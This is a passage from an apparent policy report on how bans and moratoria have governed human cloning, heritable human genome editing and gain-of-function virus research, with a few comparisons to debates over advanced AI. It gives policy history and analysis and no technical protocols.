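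The best-known claim came from Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, and the company moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests of any child, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. Comparing a child's DNA with that of the person supposedly cloned would have been easy, so the refusal is a good reason to disbelieve the claims.

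### UNESCO's attempts to reopen the treaty

In *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable* (2007), Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues at the United Nations University asked whether the declaration was enough. They found that more than 50 countries had banned reproductive cloning and none had passed a law to allow it. They argued that this was strong evidence for a rule of customary international law, which binds states because they consistently follow a practice and regard it as legally required. But they were not confident that such a rule would hold. In a university summary, they warned that the International Court of Justice could find reproductive cloning legal in some countries, and Tobin predicted that without a ban it was "just a matter of time" before cloned people existed.

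UNESCO's bioethics committee, a body of independent experts, then spent four years on the question. Its working group recommended a treaty in 2008, only more dialogue in 2009, and a treaty or moratorium in 2010. The 2008 report again tried to separate the two issues. It proposed to define reproductive cloning as placing a manipulated embryo in a womb, a distinct step that a doctor could not take by accident, and to ban only that.

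Governments still opposed a treaty. Langlois, who attended the meetings, describes American delegates asking why a treaty was being discussed again, while Germany and Brazil also preferred the status quo. One expert asked why the two countries thought a treaty premature in 2010 when they had considered one timely in 2001. The committee dropped the issue in 2011 after its own members also disagreed. Its chairman had opposed putting the working group's statement to a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, which in practice gave every member a veto.

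In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time a parallel committee of government representatives said their recommendations were timely. No drafting followed, and the experts' programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026) still describes the 2005 declaration as a non-binding political compromise.

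### Did the declaration prevent cloned children?

C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning* reported the declaration as a historic victory and quoted Costa Rica's ambassador on its "undeniable moral and political authority". Fifteen years later, Greely knew of nobody who had made a cloned baby or even tried to transfer a cloned human embryo into a woman. The declaration's supporters wanted this outcome, but little connects it to the declaration.

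For the first eight years after the declaration, nobody knew how to clone a human embryo that would survive long enough to yield stem cells, let alone a child, so restraint was hardly tested until 2013. The medical obstacles have remained severe since then. In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys, using about 80 embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. At the same rate, each human baby would require about 40 cloned embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The women and any surviving child would face serious health risks. Many people who see nothing wrong with cloning in principle still agree that attempting it now would be unethical.

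Criminal law gave doctors another reason not to attempt reproductive cloning. France made it a "crime against the human species", with up to 30 years in prison, and Australia set a maximum of 15 years. In both countries, the threat of prosecution was a much stronger deterrent than a UN resolution. But these laws don't fully explain why doctors held back, because many countries never passed one and Clonaid had already shown that a determined group could move to another country.

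Dave Karpf, in a 2024 essay on predictions in *Wired* that human cloning was inevitable, gives more weight to how science works. A cloning project would have needed money, equipment and a trained team, all willing to deceive their university and risk their careers. President Clinton had also barred federal funding for human cloning research. Karpf uses the case to question similar claims that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. He is right that a technology can stall when funders and institutions refuse to support it, although AI developers have had far more private money than anyone trying to clone a child.

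Demand for cloning is harder to judge. A clone would be a younger genetic twin with its own life, so cloning could not give grieving parents their child back. Greely would like to think people understood this, but he doubts it. He notes that bereaved couples, ambitious scientists and vain billionaires still exist, and calls the absence of new attempts "a real mystery". He also suggests that gene editing drew attention away from cloning, but none of his possible explanations involves the UN declaration.

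Medical danger and low success rates are the most convincing explanation for the apparent absence of cloned babies, since they apply in every country and would deter even people who did not care about the law. Criminal penalties and funding rules probably helped where they existed. The declaration may have reinforced an existing taboo. Argentina's president had banned human cloning research on 7 March 1997, two weeks after the news about Dolly and before UNESCO had adopted any text on cloning.

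There is better evidence that the 1997 declaration influenced lawmakers. UNESCO's annex records that the city of Buenos Aires adopted it in 2001 as the guide for its rules on human genome research. This is only one city's decision, but it is an official act that followed from a soft-law text, and the record of the 2005 declaration contains nothing as clear.

### What bundling cost

Governments agreed in 2001 that nobody should clone a child. They still agreed in 2005, and delegates from Britain, China, India, France and Singapore said so again while voting against the declaration. Because the UN tied this agreed ban to a disputed one, it produced a text that was less clear and had much less support than the one from 1997, and it lost its best chance of a treaty. Singapore's delegate complained that people who wanted to stop useful medical research had hijacked the initiative.

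Supporters of a full ban had moral and practical reasons. If destroying an embryo is as wrong as cloning a child, a treaty that bans only reproductive cloning leaves out an equally serious wrong, and many more embryos than children would be at stake. Both kinds of cloning also use the same technique until someone places the embryo in a womb, so laboratories that perfect research cloning make reproductive cloning easier. This danger is real, but the scientists who have cloned human embryos since 2013 are not known to have tried to start a pregnancy.

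It is also uncertain how much a narrow treaty would have achieved. The United States was lobbying against one by early 2002, and governments might have signed it without ratifying it, as several did with the Council of Europe's protocol. It would have done little to change the medical facts that kept doctors from trying to clone a person. It would have been most useful in countries without their own cloning laws, because a government that ratified it would have had to write one. UNESCO's working groups repeatedly named developing countries as most in need of this help.

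Countries that wanted only to stop reproductive cloning clearly lost by having that ban tied to one on research cloning. Those that regarded research cloning as equally wrong at least got a public statement of their view, though it was so loosely worded that a government could license the research and claim to comply. Neither group got a rule that changed what the other was doing. The Dutch proposal for a temporary halt to research cloning might have let governments settle the agreed ban first and return to the disputed one with better evidence, some of which would have come from reprogrammed cells within two years of the vote.

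## Heritable human genome editing and conditions for lifting a ban

Heritable human genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or an early embryo and using them to start a pregnancy. The resulting child carries the change in most or all cells and can pass it on to later generations. Ordinary gene therapy changes cells in an existing patient, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. A scientist in China announced the first gene-edited children in 2018.

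Researchers hope that heritable editing could spare families inherited diseases. Most of these families can already avoid passing on a disease by having a clinic create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer one without it. When both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, for example, each conception has a 75% chance of producing a child without the disease, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Couples whose embryos would all inherit the disorder are exceptionally rare.

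### The 2015 summit statement

CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made heritable editing a practical possibility. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China edited human embryos for the first time, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee of twelve included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

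In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions held:

- Safety: scientists have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, based on an appropriate balancing of risks, potential benefits and alternatives.
- Consensus: there is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

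The committee also called for regulatory oversight of any use and regular review of the subject. Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

This was in effect a ban conditional on safety, though it was not called one. Two months earlier, UNESCO's bioethics committee had asked states for a moratorium lasting at least until safety and efficacy were adequately proven, without mentioning consent. A Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in 1997 and binding on 29 countries, prohibits heritable changes and sets no condition for allowing them.

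### Who could find that editing is safe

The committee did not say who should decide when the safety condition is met. Since it also wanted regulatory oversight, the natural choice is a national regulator of medicines or fertility treatment.

Such a regulator would have to consider two kinds of error. The editing tool may change the wrong part of the genome, or it may change only some of the embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. If the unedited cells form the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may not work. A clinic can remove and test a few cells, but this cannot prove that the rest are correct, and testing every cell destroys the embryo. In November 2026 Wits University still described this as a major unresolved obstacle.

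Even perfect editing would not resolve all of the committee's concerns. The committee also listed harms that might depend on a person's other genes or environment, and consequences for later generations. Researchers cannot observe these in embryos in a dish, only in people who have grown up with an edit and, eventually, in their children. If the safety condition is read strictly, it therefore cannot be met before the first use.

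The committee presumably meant something looser, since it wrote of balancing risks against benefits and alternatives, as regulators do before any first trial in humans. But safety then becomes a judgement about acceptable risk, and two competent regulators could disagree given the same data. Safety was easier to establish under the American rules on recombinant DNA, because a biologist could show in the laboratory that a clone was harmless.

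### Whose consensus

The consensus condition is even harder to apply because the committee did not explain whether agreement had to be worldwide or national, how many people had to agree or who would measure it. It acknowledged that each nation regulates its own territory, but added that all nations share the human genome. It did specify that the agreement had to be about a particular application, so public support for preventing Huntington's disease would not count as support for making children taller. It also asked the academies to create a permanent forum that would include patients, faith leaders and people with disabilities, but it did not give the forum the power to declare that a consensus existed.

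Alta Charo, a law professor who helped to organise the next summit, called a global consensus "simply impossible" and asked whether it would be established by majority, polling or voting. The philosopher Françoise Baylis, a member of the 2015 committee, replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* that consensus means neither unanimity nor majority rule. She argues that the process of seeking it may matter most, because it gives people outside science a share in deciding whether to proceed at all. She thinks it plausible that scientists' real objection is to sharing that authority. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Germline genome editing* that the phrase wrongly suggests that all of society can take part, when hardship excludes much of the world.

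Baylis makes a good case for public deliberation, but deliberation cannot lift a ban until someone has the authority to announce its result. Without such a person, opponents of lifting the ban can always say that there is no consensus, and a conditional ban becomes permanent, which some of them would welcome. The similar conditions in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence have the same problem.

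Britain has shown how one country can handle the two questions separately. In 2015 Parliament voted to allow mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty mitochondrial DNA with DNA from a donor. Mitochondria are the structures that supply a cell with energy. This too is a heritable change, though a much more limited one. Parliament decided whether to permit the technique, and the fertility regulator approved its use in December 2016. A parliamentary majority is not what Baylis means by consensus, but it was clear when Parliament had made its decision.

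### He Jiankui's experiment

In February 2017 the US National Academies published a report on when trials of heritable editing might be acceptable. According to the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), trials would first need more peer-reviewed laboratory research. They would also need compelling medical reasons, a lack of reasonable alternatives, strict oversight and the greatest possible transparency.

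A month after the report appeared, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wrote an ethics proposal for a hospital. According to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*, he assured the reviewers that the Academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The Academies had no power to approve experiments in any country, and they had warned in their report that the technique was not ready for humans.

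He Jiankui edited embryos whose father had HIV. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to infection. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and Zhang (2023) counts three girls from the project. There is no proof that the edit protects them.

The organisers of the second summit, held in Hong Kong that November, had invited He Jiankui to speak without knowing what he had done. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, recall hearing the news when they arrived. Some of the organisers questioned him for more than an hour over dinner. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies*, Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, remembered that he seemed surprised by the negative reaction and left abruptly. Two days later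 he presented the work to about 400 people in the hall and more than a million online. Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, then condemned the experiment and said the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

He Jiankui told the summit that he had followed the 2017 guidelines. *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* (Begley, 2019) called this the second most shocking thing he said there. His reading was self-serving, since the organisers found that his medical reason was inadequate and that he had not been transparent, which meant he had failed some of the plainest requirements. But a flat prohibition would have been harder to misread. The report set conditions for regulators to enforce, and because no regulator was watching him, he could tell a hospital that he met them. *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*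 (Dickenson and Darnovsky, 2019) adds that he had spoken at several gene-editing meetings and had claimed that leading American and British scientists influenced him.

China had prohibited such trials in its 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cell research. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), breaking the guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. In December 2019, the court instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The legislature then added an article on research with human genomes and embryos to the Civil Code in May 2020. That December it created a crime of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos, so anyone who implants an edited embryo in a woman now risks prosecution for that act itself.

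In July 2024 a national ethics committee in China, where the 2015 summit's conditions had failed most visibly, issued guidelines that closely repeat them, including the need for a broad social consensus. The threat of prison, however, comes from the criminal law, which China changed after the scandal.

### The consensus condition disappears

The Hong Kong organisers also revised the 2015 position. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they still called clinical use irresponsible "at this time", but wrote that it could become acceptable if scientists addressed the risks and met further criteria. These included strict independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternatives and a plan for long-term follow-up. They asked for attention to "societal effects" but no longer for a societal consensus, and expected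 public acceptance to vary between countries. They also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials.

*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council saw a wider shift of this kind, from the view that editing is forbidden while its risks are unknown to the view that it is allowed once they are known. Both positions would allow the same experiments on the same evidence, but the later one treats eventual use as the normal outcome. A few weeks after the summit, the heads of three academies called for broad agreement involving society as a whole. Baylis pointed out that they meant agreement on how to proceed, not on whether to proceed.

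The 2018 criteria are easier to apply because experts can check most of them. This is partly because the organisers had removed the question on which experts have no special authority.

### The phased moratorium of 2019

Some scientists thought that another statement of principles would achieve little. Michigan Public (2018) quoted Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher, on the academies' earlier effort: "How well did that work?" David Liu of the Broad Institute suggested a formal moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos.

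In March 2019 Eric Lander, the Broad's director, and colleagues from seven countries proposed one in *Nature*. Baylis and Berg signed, as did the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The proposal, which *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* summarises, would work in steps:

1. Countries voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period. The group thought that five years might be appropriate, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).
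2. After that period, a country that wants to permit a particular use gives public notice and discusses it internationally.
3. The country evaluates openly whether the use is justified.
4. It establishes that its own society broadly agrees that the use is appropriate.
5. It makes its own decision. Other countries may decide differently, but all of them commit to acting openly.

Suppose a government wants to help couples in which one partner has two copies of the mutation for Huntington's disease, so that every embryo would inherit it. During the first five years of the ban, it could not license the treatment, however good the laboratory results were. In the sixth year, it could announce its plan, hear objections from abroad, publish its assessment and consult its citizens. If it then approved the treatment, the approval would cover only this use. A clinic that wanted to edit embryos to prevent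 heart disease would have to wait for the government to repeat the process.

The moratorium combines a date, which guarantees time for debate, with conditions, which prevent the restriction from simply expiring. Lander's group kept the idea of societal consensus but moved it to the national level, where a government can at least hold a vote or a consultation. This answers much of Charo's objection. It does less to satisfy people who believe that the human genome belongs to everyone, because one country could still approve changes that spread to others through its citizens' descendants.

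The halt would not have applied to gene therapy for existing patients, or to laboratory research that never transferred an embryo to a uterus. The research exemption was necessary because nobody could show that editing was safe without such research, but it also allowed work on techniques that could later be used to produce children. Benjamin Hurlbut, a bioethicist and critic of Asilomar, told MIT Technology Review that in assisted reproduction the step from developing a technique in the laboratory to using it this way has been short.

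### Objections and replies

The US National Institutes of Health endorsed the proposal, but others did not. In BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, the British charity that publishes BioNews, objected that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. Lander, however, wanted to ensure "that countries don't do things secretly", and it is easier to hold governments to a public pledge than to restrain a lone scientist. Norcross is probably right that the pledge itself would not have deterred He, but it might have prompted governments to write penalties into law, which China had not done before 2018.

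Doudna also declined to sign. Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* reports that she backed the academies' work on international standards instead.

Kaan and colleagues give the most detailed case against a moratorium. They argue that because a moratorium is temporary, its drafters must choose and justify either a fixed term or an event that ends it, and must define exactly what it prohibits, including any exceptions. Lander's group had answers to most of this, but its five-year term was a guess. No experiment was due to finish by then, and the term would have been the same regardless of how quickly the science advanced.

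Kaan and colleagues also expect researchers to move to countries with looser rules. Something similar had already happened with mitochondrial donation, when a New York clinic modified an embryo in the United States and doctors transferred it to the mother in Mexico to avoid breaking American law. The child was born there in April 2016. But this objection applies to national bans as much as to a moratorium, and researchers would have fewer places to go if more countries joined an agreement. Another worry is that a halt would burden related research with extra paperwork and suspicion. The written exemptions help with the paperwork, though they may not change what the public thinks of anyone who edits embryos.

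Kaan and colleagues want an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and others directly involved, instead of a moratorium or early legislation. The consensus would change as knowledge grew, and gatekeepers such as funders, universities, journals, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics would apply it. There is precedent for this, since most technologically advanced countries have written some version of an international guideline on clinical trials into their own rules. The approach would adapt faster than a treaty, but it relies on gatekeepers doing their job, and in He Jiankui's case the gatekeeper, an institutional ethics committee, did not follow the regulations. Journals also have no influence over a company that wants customers rather than publications. And because the consensus deliberately excludes lay people, it leaves open Baylis's question of who should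 decide whether to edit at all.

### Commissions, laws and the 2023 summit

Governments never adopted the Lander moratorium, and two international bodies worked on standards instead. A commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society, with members from ten countries, published a report in 2020. According to Zou and colleagues, it stressed the technique's importance for avoiding genetic disease, recommended further laboratory work and made 11 recommendations on how to supervise a move into the clinic. It described two existing regulatory systems that could provide this supervision, one for gene therapy and one for assisted reproduction.

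The World Health Organization's committee of 18 experts followed in 2021 with a governance framework for human genome editing in general, which proposed ethical principles and ways for countries to cooperate. Neither this committee nor the body before it could license or forbid a treatment. Kaan and colleagues read the framework as supporting their view that governance should be adaptable and work partly through nongovernmental gatekeepers. Also in 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Heritable editing was still not allowed, but the new label implies that it may be in the future.

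National rules were stricter than the international texts. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy countries had clear policies against heritable editing, and none allowed it. Rules on editing embryos purely for research were much less uniform. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 countries permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions) and 56 had no policy.

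The survey covered guidelines and codes as well as laws, although news reports sometimes describe the 70 policies as laws. Many of the bans are also older than the summits, so the summit statements cannot have caused them. A 2014 survey of 39 countries had already found legal bans in 25 and bans in guidelines in four more.

The best evidence of restraint after 2018 comes from Russia. The scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and argued that parents rather than scientists should decide. He had not gone ahead by the time Zou and colleagues wrote, because the Russian authorities had not approved it. Unlike He Jiankui, who had relied on secrecy, Rebrikov had announced his plans openly and then needed a permit.

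At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", saying that governance frameworks and ethical principles were not in place and that the technique did not meet the necessary safety standards. They also said public debate was important for resolving "whether this technology should be used". This restored the question that the 2018 statement had omitted, but not the requirement of consensus. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, who each chaired at least one of the summits, knew of no further attempts at heritable editing since He Jiankui's, but were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

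### Companies enter the field

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. A fixed term avoids disputes over whether consensus has been reached, but it shares the weakness of Lander's five years, which is that the end date has no connection to the evidence. The organisations' members mostly develop treatments for existing patients, so they would lose little from the halt and could suffer from another scandal.

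Three start-ups, however, were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. The attraction is partly financial. Gene therapy for an existing patient often costs millions of dollars, while Preventive co-founder Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand.

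The science had also improved. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this can cause large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes single letters of DNA. In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, Hunt (2026) reported on two studies that had used base editing in human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist who was not involved in the studies, had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but now thought therapeutic use might be possible. Researchers warned that significant obstacles remained. Most countries that allow such work require it to stop 14 days after the embryo's creation.

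Origin plans to test its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and gather enough data to persuade Congress to change the law, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Congress has long used spending legislation to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This restriction is effective, but it also prevents the agency best placed to judge whether the safety condition has been met from examining the evidence. Some of that evidence will come from companies that profit from a favourable answer. Recombinant DNA researchers had a similar interest in the outcome when they built weakened bacteria, but the National Institutes of Health had to certify each strain.

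Tie argues that if editing proves safe and can help hundreds of millions of people, it would be unethical not to pursue it. One couple who invested in Origin and donated embryos to it have been trying for years to have a child without the mutation that causes familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that often leads to bowel cancer. IVF gave them one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Each of their embryos has about a 50% chance of not inheriting the mutation, so in theory they have a reasonable alternative to editing. They might well dispute that, and none of the statements specifies how many attempts must fail before an alternative stops being reasonable.

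Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the 2023 summit, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and that a mistake made in haste could set back the whole field. Urnov believes the companies' real business is improving babies rather than preventing disease, which Tie denies. Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. Undark reports a related worry that a determined company might decide for itself when the technology is ready.

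### The position in late 2026

No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, and calls for stronger international rules continue. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

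South Africa came closest to a different approach. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing that many readers saw as encouraging the technique, although the council responsible has stated that the guidelines did not authorise it as therapy. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and asked for wider consultation. That consultation began with a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, which did not decide whether to permit heritable editing.

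The participants did not agree on the current law. South Africa's National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, but lawyers dispute whether the same section covers editing. At the dialogue, Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, proposed treating heritable editing as part of constitutionally protected reproductive autonomy. The state would then have to justify any restriction, whereas the 2015 committee had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

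## Pauses on gain-of-function virus research

Several pauses in virology took effect, unlike the moratorium that Lander's group proposed for heritable genome editing, so they are easier to judge. Influenza researchers halted some of their own experiments in 2012, and the US government stopped funding a wider set in 2014 and again in 2025.

All of these halts concerned gain-of-function research. In biology, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger activity (U.S. Government, 2014). In policy debates, it usually means making a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this work to learn whether a virus could evolve the same changes in nature, and to prepare vaccines and surveillance in case it does.

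The term "gain-of-function" caused further confusion at a US Senate hearing in July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research on coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's institute for infectious diseases, denied it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) attributes the dispute to their different definitions. Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, which the Wuhan work did. Fauci meant research that met the government's test for special review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not.

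### The voluntary pause of 2012

In late 2011, two teams were trying to publish studies of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. A federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, but it could not require them to do so.

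On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that they agreed to stop any research leading to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and any experiment with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They made no exceptions and defined the pause by type of experiment, without listing the projects it would stop.

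The pause had an end date but set no safety test for resuming the work. The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of their research and to let governments decide how to oversee it. The scientists behind the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA were worried about their own experiments, but the flu researchers were mostly responding to other people's worries. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), a news release written by *Nature*, refers to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape. Fouchier acknowledged that another motive was concern that the government might step in and stop the research.

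Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to produce an international plan. It did prove too short, and the researchers extended the pause. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that it had gone on long enough. By then, national authorities had reached different conclusions about how to do the work safely. Advisers to the Dutch government still considered the containment in Fouchier's original permit appropriate, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest containment level for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people.

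The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They cited published safety measures and new recommendations from the World Health Organization. But the aims were to explain the work and give governments time to review their policies, so the signatories could judge for themselves when they had done enough. They still told colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet set conditions, including the United States, or anywhere with US funding.

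The voluntary pause covered experiments but not publication. In March 2012 the advisory board reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers appeared that year, while the researchers who had made the viruses were still observing the pause.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported several accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated samples, found old vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or removed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an enhanced pandemic virus, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits.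 Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate.

On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for some of this research. The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the respiratory route, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could still run computer models, do experiments that produced no infectious virus, and test naturally occurring viruses if they did not expect to enhance them. An agency head could also exempt a project by stating in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

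NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. It wrote to the lead researchers asking them to assess whether their own experiments were covered, so the number could still change. Affected work under government contracts had to stop, but researchers with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily.

The funding pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy after public deliberation. Officials expected this process to take less than a year, but it took more than three. It included two symposia at the National Academies, a risk-benefit analysis by a contractor, recommendations from the advisory board in May 2016 and White House guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, issued its own rules in December 2017, which ended the pause for the research it funded. Other departments did not issue such rules, so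 the pause formally continued for the research they funded.

Unlike biologists under the 1976 NIH guidelines, researchers whose work the US government paused in 2014 could not get the restrictions eased by producing their own safety evidence. They could request an exception, but otherwise they had to wait for officials to finish writing a policy.

### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 rules replaced the pause with case-by-case review and did not use the phrase "gain-of-function". They applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen made more transmissible or virulent and, as a result, likely to be both highly virulent and capable of spreading uncontrollably among people. The rules exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

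A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If NIH then expected the work to create or use such a pathogen, it sent the proposal to a departmental panel, which considered eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question equally well. The panel could block funding, but NIH could still decline to fund a proposal the panel had approved.

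Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. If a virus would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, studying it does little to protect anyone, and a laboratory escape is the most likely way for it to cause an outbreak.

Only four proposals reached the panel in seven years. The first two, which the government had frozen in 2014, went ahead with changes. The third received money only for the parts that involved no enhanced pathogen, and the panel rejected the fourth in 2024. The low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It also fits poorly with a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the reviewers were missing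 most of the research, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

The definition probably explains some of the gap. The 2014 pause covered any research expected to increase the harm or transmissibility of three groups of viruses, whereas the 2017 rules applied only if the resulting pathogen would be dangerous in both respects.

### From review to prohibition

In December 2022 Congress instructed the White House to establish or update a single policy for all federal agencies. The resulting policy, issued in May 2024, covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease and ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. But it dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds this change hard to explain and fears that researchers could now justify risking a pandemic by citing the unknown future value of basic knowledge.

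The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That week President Trump issued an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy on 7 May. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such research. In June it ordered grantees to search their own projects for such research and refused to consider exceptions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

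The permanent rules followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes if it could also seriously damage society. Research that "could potentially" have such a result needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, normally within 90 days. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

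This ban has no set condition for lifting it, although the White House must review the policy at least every four years. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended in 2025 on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The July policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, which would put the deadline in mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on 17 November without mentioning any agency guidance.

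### What a funder can stop

The US government needed no new law to restrict this research, because it could withhold funding. This was already clear in January 2013, when Kawaoka signed the letter ending the voluntary pause but could not restart his own studies. WGBH's *scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) explains that officials were still deciding which experiments federal money could support. Fouchier also received American funding, so the decision mattered for his work in the Netherlands, where a US law would have been harder to apply.

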